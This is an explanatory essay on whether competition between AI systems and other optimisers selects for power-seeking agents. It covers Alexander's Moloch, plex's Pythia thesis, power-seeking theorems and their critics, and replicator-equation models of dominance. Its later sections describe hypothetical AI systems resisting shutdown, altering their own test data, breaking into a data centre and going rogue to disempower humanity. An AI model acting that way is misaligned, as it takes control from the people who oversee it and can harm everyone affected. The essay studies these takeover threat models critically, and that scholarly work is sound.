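# Does competition between optimising systems end in the dominance of agents that pursue power?

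## What does the argument claim?

The convergence argument holds that when optimising systems compete, those that put most into gaining power outgrow the rest, until little else survives. Most people who discuss it have artificial intelligence in mind, because AI systems can multiply quickly and improve their successors, but the reasoning applies equally to companies, states and bacteria. The argument requires only ordinary rivalry that goes on for long enough, not the single machine with bad goals that is the more familiar worry about AI.

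Suppose two AI systems each run an investment fund. They start with equal capital and earn 10 per cent a year on it. System A reinvests all its income. System B reinvests four fifths and gives the rest to hospitals, so its capital grows by 8 per cent a year. After fifty years A has two and a half times as much as B, and after two hundred and fifty it owns about 99 per cent of their combined capital. B falls behind only because its gifts slow its growth, not because A attacks it or because it invests badly. If there were ten thousand funds instead of two, and new funds copied the policies of the biggest old ones, then according to the argument almost all the capital would end up with systems that spend only on growth.

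### The vocabulary

Optimisation is the search for options that score higher on some measure, such as profit, accuracy or number of offspring. An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of goals. Optimisation often involves an agent, but it does not require one. Natural selection optimises animals for survival without having any goals, and a market does something similar to firms.

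In this debate, power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes through resources, knowledge, influence or position. Its sources include a fund's capital, a spy's files, a columnist's readership and a minister's office. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power. An agent may seek power as a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental goal, which it wants only because it helps achieve other goals. For example, a system that wants money only to fund hospitals is seeking power as an instrumental goal.

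Selection is any process in which some variants persist, grow or multiply more than others because of their traits. Fitness is the rate at which a variant grows or gains copies in a given environment, so A is fitter than B where growth depends on capital, but might not be where regulators favour charitable funds. In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals must vary in some trait, offspring must resemble their parents in that trait (heredity), and the variants must leave different numbers of descendants (differential propagation). These conditions don't require genes or living things, which is why writers on AI think they can apply them to AI.

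A stable equilibrium is a state to which a population returns after small disturbances. If a few funds like B enter a market made up entirely of funds like A, their share shrinks and the market returns to what it was. A market made up entirely of funds like B can stay as it is for centuries, but only as long as nobody founds a fund like A. Once somebody does, that fund's share grows every year and the market never returns to its old state. Proponents of the convergence argument think that a world of many different values is like the market of B funds.

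### Six premises and a conclusion

The argument rests on six premises.

1. Competing systems differ in how much they put into gaining power.
2. Those who hold power can reinvest it to gain more.
3. Pursuing anything else costs growth.
4. The disposition passes to copies and successors.
5. Nothing effective restrains the winners.
6. The process runs long enough.

If all six hold, systems that pursue power come to hold nearly all of it, and a population of such systems is a stable equilibrium.

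Premises 1 to 4 contain Lewontin's conditions. Premise 1 supplies variation, premise 4 supplies heredity, and premises 2 and 3 together imply that power-seekers propagate faster. Premises 5 and 6 describe the surroundings, which matter because a selective advantage changes little if somebody cancels it or if it has only a short time to work.

Premise 4 is a substantive assumption, as an example from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander shows. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) discusses the Quiverfull movement, Christians who believe that God wants them to have as many children as possible. The movement's own writers calculate that a group which starts at 2 per cent of the population, and has eight children per couple where everyone else has two, makes up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the children stay, and the same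 writers admit that 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. If that rate held for Quiverfull families, an average of 1.6 children per couple would remain, which is below replacement, and without converts the group would shrink. For AI, the corresponding question is how much of a system's disposition survives in the next version. An exact copy of a program keeps all of it, but a successor that engineers train afresh, on new data and for new customers, may keep much less.

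Premise 3 is the one that people most often accept too quickly. Some good conduct helps a competitor succeed. Alexander describes a coffee plantation in a fierce price war, whose owner would cut anything to get ahead. But buyers would leave if the coffee got much worse, and pickers would leave if wages fell too low. As long as success depends on pleasing both groups, competition works partly in their favour, so premise 3 is false of many goals at many times. Alexander thinks this arrangement is fragile, and his examples of how it breaks are convincing: a pesticide that raises the yield but harms drinkers without their knowledge, or a robot that picks more cheaply than any person. The argument needs only the weaker premise that *some* of what people care about always slows growth, and that the amount rises as machines take over the work.

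The time needed to satisfy premise 6 depends on the size of the advantage. In the example of the two funds, B still had more than a quarter of the total after fifty years.

### From dominance to disaster

The conclusion is about shares of power and includes no claim about human beings. It takes further steps to conclude that people would lose control or die.

One assumption is that the winners are neither people nor bound to do what people want, which the six premises do not guarantee. A company run by humans for humans, with obedient AI systems, could in principle be the most power-seeking competitor, and then the outcome would be rule by a ruthless company. Proponents answer that human involvement is one of the competitive disadvantages in premise 3, because people are slow, need to eat and sleep, and want things other than growth. Alexander makes the economic version of this point with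 wages. Once a machine can do whatever a person with an IQ of 80 can do, better and more cheaply, employers have no reason to hire that person, and the same then happens to people with IQs of 120 and 180. People who earn nothing also buy nothing, so they stop mattering as customers too. If it goes that far, loss of human control follows fairly directly, since people would have little left to bargain with.

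The argument ends in human extinction only if the winners also want the finite things that keep people alive, such as land, sunlight and the matter of the Earth. Otherwise, humanity might hold a tiny share of an enormous economy and live very well on it. In the example, B's share dwindles to almost nothing, but after fifty years its capital is about forty-seven times larger than at the start. Alexander considers whether the winners might leave people a small reserve, and rejects the idea with a parable about rats racing to fill an island. The rats do not set aside a corner where a few can live at leisure and make art, because any rats that did so would lose ground to rats that used the corner for food.

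The parable works only if competition stays so intense that even a trivial concession is fatal. In the two-fund example, a concession of one part in a million would barely hurt A for a very long time. Extinction therefore requires premises 5 and 6 to hold in full, so that no power can protect the reserve and the race never ends, whereas loss of control could happen under much looser conditions.

### Useful, sought, selected

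Discussions of AI and power often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that power is useful for most goals is known as instrumental convergence. It implies that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version, a list of "basic AI drives" that includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls power useful "almost by definition", in a passage quoted in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to turn the claim into theorems, but Thorstad (2024) disputes how much those theorems show in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

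The usefulness of power does not by itself imply that an individual AI will seek it. The AI must also be a consequentialist agent, meaning one that chooses actions by their predicted effects (the term implies no moral theory here). Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains what people assume when they predict that an AI built to make paperclips would try to make itself smarter. One assumption is that the AI can forecast the results of self-improvement.

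Many capable systems do not choose in this way. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* describes a program trained to label examples correctly that gets a chance to alter its own test data so that its answers come out right. An agent that wanted high accuracy would take that chance, but in the experience of the machine-learning researcher who wrote the piece, typical programs of this kind do not. According to the strong version of the "convergent rationality thesis", even such a program would come to take such chances, given enough capacity and enough pressure to optimise. This resembles the convergence argument, but it concerns what happens inside a single learner without competitors.

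Much the same is true of an AI trained only to predict text. It takes no account of how its outputs affect the world. As *power seeking agents will likely be developed* points out, it therefore has no tendency to seize computing power to predict better. According to the essay, this will probably change once developers reward AI systems for the results of long sequences of actions.

The convergence argument proper concludes that competition leaves only power-seekers, which is a claim about populations. It could be true even if hardly any AI sought power to begin with. Given the six premises, one power-seeker in a thousand AIs is enough, because it and its copies outgrow the other 999. But if every AI sought power, the claim could still be false, since rivals of similar strength might block one another so that none became dominant. A laboratory test in which a model resists being switched off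 is evidence about that model, but it doesn't show whether such models would win customers, attract investment and multiply faster than docile ones.

### Land, Alexander and plex

The idea reached the AI debate through Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s wrote about capitalism in the manner of science fiction. In "Machinic Desire" (1993, according to *notes towards an accelerationist theology*), he presented the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. In "The Cult of Gnon" (2013, according to *rationalist gods*), Land used the name Gnon for what determines which things survive. The name comes from the initials of "Nature or Nature's God" read backwards, and it refers to reality, whatever anyone believes about it.

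Land comes closest to an argument in a blog post called "Against Orthogonality", which disputes the orthogonality thesis, the view that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Malcolm Pollack reproduces the central passage in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017). In it, Land asserts that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and that every final value in nature began as a means which grew out of proportion. Pollack does not side with Land on this point, but he finds the claim about origins plausible, since love, loyalty and honour may all have arisen because they helped our ancestors' genes to spread.

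Even granting that, evolution is awkward for Land's argument, because billions of years of merciless competition produced animals that care about their young and their friends for their own sake. The origin of a value does not settle whether it lasts. Land also claims that a mind free to improve itself will beat one that has to serve an outside purpose. This claim is another form of premise 3, and it supports the convergence argument better. Unlike nearly everyone who has since taken up the idea, Land welcomes the outcome.

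Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" turned this into something close to social science. Moloch is the god of child sacrifice whom Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl" made an emblem of modern civilisation. Alexander uses the name for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and nearly everyone ends up worse off. He gives fourteen examples, among them arms races, sweatshops, the failure of scientists and journals to switch to more reliable methods, and the spread of farming. In each of the more intense cases, competitors get a chance to sacrifice some value for a competitive edge. Those who take it prosper and the others die out or copy them, after which nobody has an edge any more and the value is gone. On the rats' island, which can feed ten thousand, a sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food loses slightly fewer members in each generation, until no rats make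 art.

Alexander also asks why the world is not already like that, and gives four reasons. Resources are sometimes plentiful, so the less competitive can survive for a while. Physical limits mean that some sacrifices gain nothing; a slave-owner who stops feeding his slaves, for example, gets less work out of them. Many contests, like the one between coffee plantations, reward the winners for satisfying people. And people coordinate through laws, customs and governments. Plentiful resources count against premise 6, but only for a while. Physical limits and the rewards for satisfying people weaken premise 3, and coordination contradicts premise 5. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three restraints. He is less sure about coordination, which technology can also strengthen, though he thinks it would be useless against a superintelligence stronger than everybody else combined.

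The strongest version of the argument is "Pythia", an essay by plex, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The title is Land's name for the end state, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. Pythia is an extremely intelligent entity with no values left except its own growth. More intelligent agents, plex argues, see further ahead and make better choices, so their power compounds faster. Any agent that invests less than the maximum in its own power loses to agents that invest everything. If this process continues to its end, plex writes, everyone on Earth dies, and the planet and then the Sun become raw material.

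Elsewhere plex calls the underlying claim the Convergent Consequentialist Cognition Thesis. Roughly, patterns that steer the world towards states in which they can steer it more tend to win out over time, and other values lose weight wherever they compete with this one. An agent can foresee and control only so much of the future, so any capacity it uses to secure beauty or fairness, for example, is not available for gaining more capacity. Plex concludes that the agents left at the end of competition are those that want power for its own sake, even if they show other preferences in some environments. This conclusion goes beyond the six premises, which cover how much a system puts into power but not why.

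plex acknowledges not having a proof of the thesis and calls the statement above a "very pre-formal intuition". The thesis was partly a response to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had complained that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a demonstration. plex thinks the thesis is correct but concedes that Amodei is not unreasonable to want a proof. According to plex, the existing theorems on power come closest but don't establish quite what the thesis needs. plex has asked mathematicians in the field to work on the problem.

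One reader of the thesis replied that it contains two claims. The first is that conditions favouring consequentialist agents are bound to arise, and the second is that such agents are bound to take over once those conditions hold. plex suspects that some version of the second claim may be provable, but gave up on proving the first for every case because some civilisations can coordinate. plex still expects virtually every civilisation like ours to end up with those conditions. This is a forecast about politics, which no theorem about agents will settle.

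plex also applies the thesis inside the agent. The usual escape from competition is a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-making order at the top level, able to prevent threats to itself. But a singleton has parts, plex argues, and some of them will behave like smaller agents, so that the drift towards power-seeking continues within. In plex's view it works on several scales at once: among circuits in a neural network, among the agents themselves, and among the larger bodies that agents make up.

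This is the least supported claim in the strong version. The six premises would also have to hold for the parts, which must differ in how much influence they seek, be able to use influence to gain more, and keep what they gain. Cells in a body sometimes meet these conditions, and the result is cancer, one of Alexander's fourteen examples. Yet most bodies hold cancer off for decades, because the immune system and many other mechanisms work against it. It is far less clear whether circuits in a neural network meet the conditions at all, since during training an outside procedure sets their strengths according to how well the whole network performs.

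When asked whether Pythia is inevitable, plex answers "probably not", because a powerful system could check itself for drifting values or restore an earlier, uncorrupted copy of itself. A good order might then last indefinitely.

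## Is power useful for almost any goal?

Omohundro published his list of drives in 2008, but later writers quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom wrote that some means are convergent in that "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that both Omohundro and Bostrom expected a superintelligent agent to want to survive, acquire resources, improve itself and keep whatever goals it has.

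An agent built to make paperclips will make no more if somebody switches it off or reprograms it to destroy them. Money and computing capacity help with both making paperclips and curing malaria. The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most items on lists of things useful for almost any goal are forms of power, since survival, resources and information all increase what an agent can bring about.

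Much of the later dispute is about Bostrom's inference from something being useful to an agent to the agent being likely to pursue it. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because the attempt would take years and would probably fail.

### One ending or three

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of the thesis. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They studied what the optimal policies for *most* reward functions have in common.

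An agent at a fork can go left or right. Left leads to an end state W, where the agent stays for ever. Right leads to a junction, from which it can move to any one of three other end states, X, Y or Z. The agent maximises its average reward over the long run, so only the reward of its end state matters. The four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, in some order. The 10 falls on W in six of the 24 possible orders and on X, Y or Z in the other eighteen, so going right is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions.

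Whatever the particular numbers, if W has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of X, Y or Z makes going right optimal. Each reward function that favours the left therefore has three rearranged versions that favour the right, and no two reward functions share a version. "Most" in the theorem means most rearrangements of any given reward function. Turner and colleagues proved only that at least as many rearrangements favour the larger set of endings as favour the smaller one. The ratio of three to one comes from a later paper.

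They define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of the best result the agent could obtain from there. In symbols, with γ for the weight that the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one, it is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where V(s) is the most reward that the agent can collect from state s onwards and R(s) is the reward of s itself, over which it no longer has any control. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, W has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to take whatever reward W carries. The junction has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three such numbers. Going right therefore seeks power, and for most reward functions it is also optimal. The two can come apart, and the paper includes an environment in which seeking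 power is a detour for most reward functions.

Designers of AI agents often model shutdown as a state that the agent cannot leave. Shutdown is then like W, and the other side of the fork contains everything the agent could do if it kept running. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost can reach only one ending, the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands. Most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghost, although few resemble the game's real score.

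The theorem has demanding assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent's policy is optimal, which is rarely true of a trained system in a complicated environment. The larger set of options has to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. All rearrangements of a reward function count equally, although designers do not choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this last point, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function without bad incentives. They also conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

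### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the assumption that the agent is optimal with *retargetability*. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. In the fork example, the setting is the reward function. Suppose that for every setting that sends an agent to W, there are *n* rearranged settings that send it to the other side, with no setting counted twice. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the other side as to W. The proof uses the same swapping argument as before and doesn't assume that the agent chooses well.

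Very different procedures are retargetable. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks the small set of outcomes only if the number is 1. Another learns by trial and error which action gives the most reward. They also prove retargetability for any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes (the average of their values, weighted by probability), which would include an agent that reliably picks the worst option. A procedure that goes left whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

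An agent that picks an end state at random also "tends to seek power" in this sense, though it has no use for power and isn't trying to get any. It usually ends up on the right because most of the end states are there. So the result describes where agents end up, and we would need a further argument to draw conclusions about what they want.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which rewards are rare, an algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so changing the reward can't make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores much better, can probably learn to reach many parts of the level, so the reward determines where it goes. If this pattern is general, the theorem applies more strongly to agents as they become more useful. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation, and they list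 cases that their results don't cover, including an AI whose goals agree with human interests.

### What random desires imply

Gallow takes literally the claim that we can infer nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence, and so treats the agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires. These desires are represented by a score for each complete way the world might go. Every world has the same expected score, and knowing one world's score gives no information about any other's. Gallow then asks what a rational agent with such desires would do.

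An agent with randomly chosen goals is equally likely to prefer either of two options in a single decision. With three or more options, some biases appear. One is towards acts with more predictable outcomes. An act that is certain to lead to one world may be wonderful or terrible for the agent, whereas the value of an act that could lead to any of a hundred worlds averages out near the middle. The predictable act is therefore more likely to rank best, and also more likely to rank worst. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This bias has no obvious connection with power. If anything, it counts against self-improvement, because the results are hard to foresee.

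Another bias favours keeping one's present desires, at least in many simple decisions. Of the items on Bostrom's list, this one holds up best, but it too has been challenged. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent is not irrational for abandoning a goal, so rational agents need not tend to preserve their goals.

The last bias favours choices that lead to further choices. At the fork, a random agent that picks a whole plan in advance has four plans, three of which begin by going right, so Gallow's method and the theorem give the same result here. But a choice can lead to further choices without bringing more power or a longer life. Suppose the agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with safety, so this bias makes the agent likely to risk its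 life.

Much depends on the model's assumption that an agent scores each outcome independently. Such an agent might rate a world with a million paperclips very highly and one with a million and one very low. Money is of no general use to it, because it has no project that more money would advance. Agents that people would describe as having goals value similar outcomes similarly, and for them resources look more useful than Gallow's model allows. Gallow fairly replies that those who argue from total ignorance about an AI's goals cannot also assume that the goals have a convenient structure. They have to explain where the structure comes from, which means looking at how people build the systems.

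### Which option gives more power?

Tarsney keeps the idea of random goals but does not require the scores of different outcomes to be independent. On this account, an agent's power depends on which lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the option expands the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would give something up or take some risk to get it. Tarsney thinks that, with some idealisation, money, energy and computing capacity come close to expanding the range in this way.

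Few real choices are so clear, since almost every choice creates some opportunities and removes others. In such cases, there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney's proof uses a pair of options that can be illustrated with four possible outcomes. Under option A, the agent rules out one outcome and has a 1/3 chance of getting each of the other three. Under option B, it raises the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and has a 1/6 chance of getting each of the others.

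An agent that finds one outcome worthless and the other three perfect prefers A, because A lets it rule out the worthless outcome while B leaves a 1/6 chance of getting it. An agent that values only one outcome prefers B, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Without some knowledge of what an agent wants, we cannot say which option it is more likely to take, so no complete ranking of situations by power can also predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

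The difficulty is smaller when more power is at stake. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected-utility maximiser ranks anything above it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of gaining that much control would therefore be tempted to try under almost any goal, unless its prospects were already excellent or it would have to give up a lot in the attempt. Tarsney thinks the thesis may be relatively uninformative in a multipolar world, where even the strongest agents cannot hope to control everything and pursuing power is risky.

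This makes it harder to rest the convergence argument on the thesis, because the argument begins with many competitors of roughly comparable strength, and that is where the usefulness of power predicts least about what each of them will do. One agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without another losing it. If each person in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

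### The thesis proved and the thesis needed

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help many agents achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the further claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for AI catastrophe need this third claim, but Thorstad thinks their proponents usually defend something much weaker. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

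Thorstad argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues does not close the gap. The theorem mostly concerns avoiding shutdown, which would explain why people could not easily stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. Seeking power in the theorem's sense could also mean seeking the best possible position to save the whales.

Thorstad's neatest objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep, and it can move freely within the network but never leave. In the fork example, replacing W with nine such states puts the highest reward on the left in three quarters of cases. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If a capable agent would instead see that counting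 sheep in one room is much like counting sheep in another, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and counting them does not show that agents will avoid shutdown.

A defender can reply that many goals are sensitive to differences between the futures open to a running agent, while few are sensitive to differences between the rooms of Dreamland. That seems partly right, but it assumes something about which goals are likely, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption. Thorstad makes the same objection about rearranged goals in general. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference. Listing more crimes that a person might have preferred adds bad rearrangements without making any of them more likely.

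Turner, the lead author of both theorems, has come to a related view. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (Turner, 2026) replies to people who hold that the danger lies in the space of possible plans, whatever the AI is like. Rob Bensinger, for example, wrote in 2023 that if we picked a random plan from all those that would achieve something as ambitious as emulating a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Turner calls this "success-conditioned convergence" because it is a claim about most *successful plans*, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*. Either way, one has to assume something about how the AI selects plans, which is what Turner means by its psychology. Picking at random is one way of selecting them, and an AI with an aversion to lying would select differently. The world determines how much success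 an AI gives up by keeping to safe plans, but whether it accepts that loss depends on its psychology.

One reader suggested that dangerous plans might be avoidable in principle but still be what we get unless someone works very precisely to avoid them. The reader compared this to two containers of gas connected by an open sliding door. When somebody closes the door, almost certainly neither side will hold more than 55 per cent of the particles, because very few arrangements are so lopsided. In principle, one could open and close the door fast enough to sort the particles, but the count of arrangements still explains what happens when an ordinary person closes an ordinary door. The reader did not claim to know whether dangerous plans are like this, which depends on how closely the making of AI systems resembles blind sampling.

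In a footnote, Turner mentions a different reason to expect danger, which is that AIs that put success first may be more profitable and so more likely to be deployed. Turner classes this as an argument about economic competition. It is close to the convergence argument and doesn't depend on counting goals or plans.

### When would an agent act on the reason?

An agent can have a reason to seek power but better reasons not to. In an essay on when to worry about AI systems "going rogue", Carlsmith defines the term as seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended, and sorts the requirements into three groups.

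The agency requirements are that the AI makes plans that drive its behaviour, sticks to them, and considers seizing power among its options. The motivation requirements are that it cares at least somewhat about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to acquire power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may not have time to break into a data centre, even if the extra computing capacity would help a lot. Carlsmith expects ordinary commercial development to produce agents that meet these requirements or come close, because companies want AI that can carry out long projects.

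He is much less sure about the incentive requirements, under which going rogue has to be the better choice overall. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting ten million dollars and a life on the run. Against that she weighs how much she likes her present life, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. Put crudely in symbols, she steals if

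p(G − C) − (1 − p)L > S,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the value to her of the money, *C* her dislike of what she would have to do, *L* the badness of failure and *S* the value of carrying on as before.

Older discussions of AI risk could say so little about incentives because they concerned a hypothetical superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. In the formula, *p* is then close to 1, so failure hardly matters. *C* is close to zero, because among so many routes the AI can probably find one that its scruples allow. The condition reduces to *G* > *S*, and even a faint preference for having the world at its disposal is enough to meet it. Without such an overwhelming advantage, every term matters again. Carlsmith thus reaches much the same conclusion as Tarsney by analysing incentives. He adds that the same simple argument applies to a group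 of AIs that could easily take over together, or that could each easily go rogue separately.

But the power-seeking in the convergence argument need not be rogue. An investment fund that reinvests all its income breaks no law and deceives nobody, and if it fails, it suffers an ordinary business loss. For this kind of growth, *C* and *L* may be small even when no competitor is close to dominating the rest. The conditions for a coup are therefore much stricter than those for steady accumulation, and evidence that AI systems would refuse to take part in a coup is not evidence that they would refuse to accumulate power steadily.

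### What this gives the convergence argument

The thesis gives some support to premise 2, that those who hold power can reinvest it to gain more. If resources help with a very wide range of goals, getting more resources is normally one of those goals. But whether power compounds, and how fast, depends on particular markets and technologies. The agent at the fork uses its options once and gains no new ones. Resources do produce more resources in a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, but as Tarsney describes it, the rules by which they do so are among the model's assumptions.

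Premise 1 is that competitors differ in how much they put into gaining power, and the objections support it better than the thesis does. Agents can be easy or hard to please, patient or impatient, scrupulous or not, and each difference affects how much power they seek. According to the convergence argument, agents like Thorstad's, which would never rob a bank, will lose ground, so his example doesn't count against the argument.

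The theorems alone do not support that prediction, because they describe a single agent in a fixed environment, without rivals, copying or bankruptcy. The fact that three quarters of reward functions favour going right does not imply that three quarters of AI systems will go right, let alone that the proportion will rise from one generation to the next.

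## How does a small advantage become dominance?

How far a faster-growing type spreads depends on the size of its advantage, how long the advantage lasts and what works against it.

### The replicator equation

Let X be the capital of all the power-seeking funds in a market, and Y the capital of all the others. X grows at a rate *a* and Y at a slower rate *b*, both compounded continuously. The power-seekers' share of the total is p = X/(X + Y), and their growth advantage is s = a − b. The total grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by share, which is ap + b(1 − p). The power-seekers' share grows at the rate by which X outpaces that average:

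a − [ap + b(1 − p)] = (a − b)(1 − p) = s(1 − p).

Multiplying by p gives the change in the share per year:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p).

This is the replicator equation for two types, which biologists use with offspring in place of returns. It relies on all six premises. The factor p(1 − p) is zero when all funds are alike, so without variation (premise 1) nothing changes. The advantage *s* exists because funds can reinvest what they earn (premise 2) and because other spending slows growth (premise 3). The equation also assumes that power-seeking capital stays power-seeking (premise 4), that nobody intervenes (premise 5), and that *s* stays constant (premise 6).

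The ratio of X to Y is easier to work with than the share because it multiplies by e^(st) over *t* years. Suppose both types earn 10 per cent a year, but one spends a tenth of its return on other aims and so grows at 9 per cent, which makes s = 0.01. From equal shares, the power-seekers reach 99 per cent when the ratio is 99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years. If returns are 100 per cent a year, spending a tenth of them lowers growth by ten percentage points, and the same change takes about 46 years.

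| Power-seekers' starting share | Years to 99% at 10% returns | Years to 99% at 100% returns |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 460 | 46 |
| one in a thousand | 1,150 | 115 |
| one in a million | 1,840 | 184 |

If power-seekers start as one in a million of the population instead of half, their takeover takes only four times as long. But the equation describes large populations, and a very rare type can die out by chance. If a lone power-seeking program leaves 1.01 copies on average, every other program leaves one, and the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the power-seeker's line has about a 2 per cent chance of lasting. Power-seekers may have to arise dozens of times before one of their lines lasts.

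Higher returns shorten the wait but do not reduce the growth required. In both versions of the example, the power-seekers' capital multiplies by about 10^20 before they hold 99 per cent of the total. If the other type spends a fraction *f* of its return, the factor is 99^(1/f), which is only about 9,800 when *f* is one half. The Sun gives off roughly 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as humanity uses. If capital needs energy in anything like today's proportions, it would need more than the Sun's entire output long before a one-tenth difference in spending produced dominance.

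Shares can still change after expansion stops, because the change depends only on the difference between growth rates. The power-seekers might grow by half a per cent a year while everyone else shrinks by half a per cent. But this requires the others to be losing what they already have. A fund that holds its property securely and replaces what wears out can spend the rest of its income on hospitals indefinitely without shrinking.

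### Lotka's principle

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the biophysicist Alfred Lotka started from the idea that organisms compete for available energy, so those that capture more of it and use it to preserve their species have the advantage. He argued that as long as some energy and matter remain untapped, selection favours organisms that tap them, and the total flow of energy through living things increases. When the supply is limited, selection favours those that use energy most economically.

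This resembles the later convergence argument, with energy in place of power. Selection can only act on types that exist, however, and Lotka thought it probable, but not certain, that suitable ones would eventually appear. The principle applied only "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject", and Lotka admitted that what this phrase meant still had to be worked out.

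Later writers have made stronger claims. In *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Bettencourt describes Lotka as equating fitness with the ability to obtain energy, and thinks this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Those laws imply that every organism needs energy, but not that taking more is always an advantage.

Selection for power in the physicist's sense, useful work per second, need not favour the fastest consumption of resources. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, describe how two of Lotka's successors, the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton, analysed a pulley on which a falling weight lifts a load. A weight much heavier than the load lifts it quickly but wastes most of the energy when it hits the ground. A weight only slightly heavier wastes little energy but lifts the load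 slowly. The pulley does the most useful work per second with a weight between these extremes, when it loses about half the energy.

### Leaks and penalties

Some of the power-seeking capital may pass each year to people or programs with other aims. Heirs may be more generous than the founder, or a company may retrain a model and change its disposition. If this happens at a rate *u*, the equation becomes

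dp/dt = s p(1 − p) − u p,

and the share stops changing at p = 1 − u/s. With s = 0.01 and u = 0.002, the power-seekers settle at 80 per cent. This is a stable equilibrium, since a smaller share grows and a larger one shrinks. If the leak is at least as large as the advantage, the power-seekers die out, as the Quiverfull movement would if four fifths of its children left.

An advantage of one per cent a year lasts only if the disposition to seek power is passed on very reliably. Over a generation of twenty-five years, a leak of one per cent a year leaves about 78 per cent of power-seeking capital with its disposition. Families that pass on their ambition less reliably than that would lose ground despite faster growth. With returns of 100 per cent, *s* is 0.1 and power-seekers can withstand much larger losses. If companies replaced every system once a year, roughly one successor in ten would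 have to lose the disposition to stop the takeover. Premise 4 therefore requires the leak to be small compared with the advantage, but it doesn't require perfect copying. A leak in the opposite direction, from other aims to power-seeking, would keep power-seekers from disappearing completely.

If a law or custom reduces power-seekers' annual growth rate by *c*, their advantage falls from *s* to *s* − *c*. When the advantage is one percentage point, a penalty of half a point only doubles the time to dominance. A penalty of one and a half points reverses the outcome, but slowly. Power-seekers who hold 99 per cent of the capital would take about 920 years to fall to half. So a modest restraint can make premise 5 fail, provided that it exceeds the advantage and lasts.

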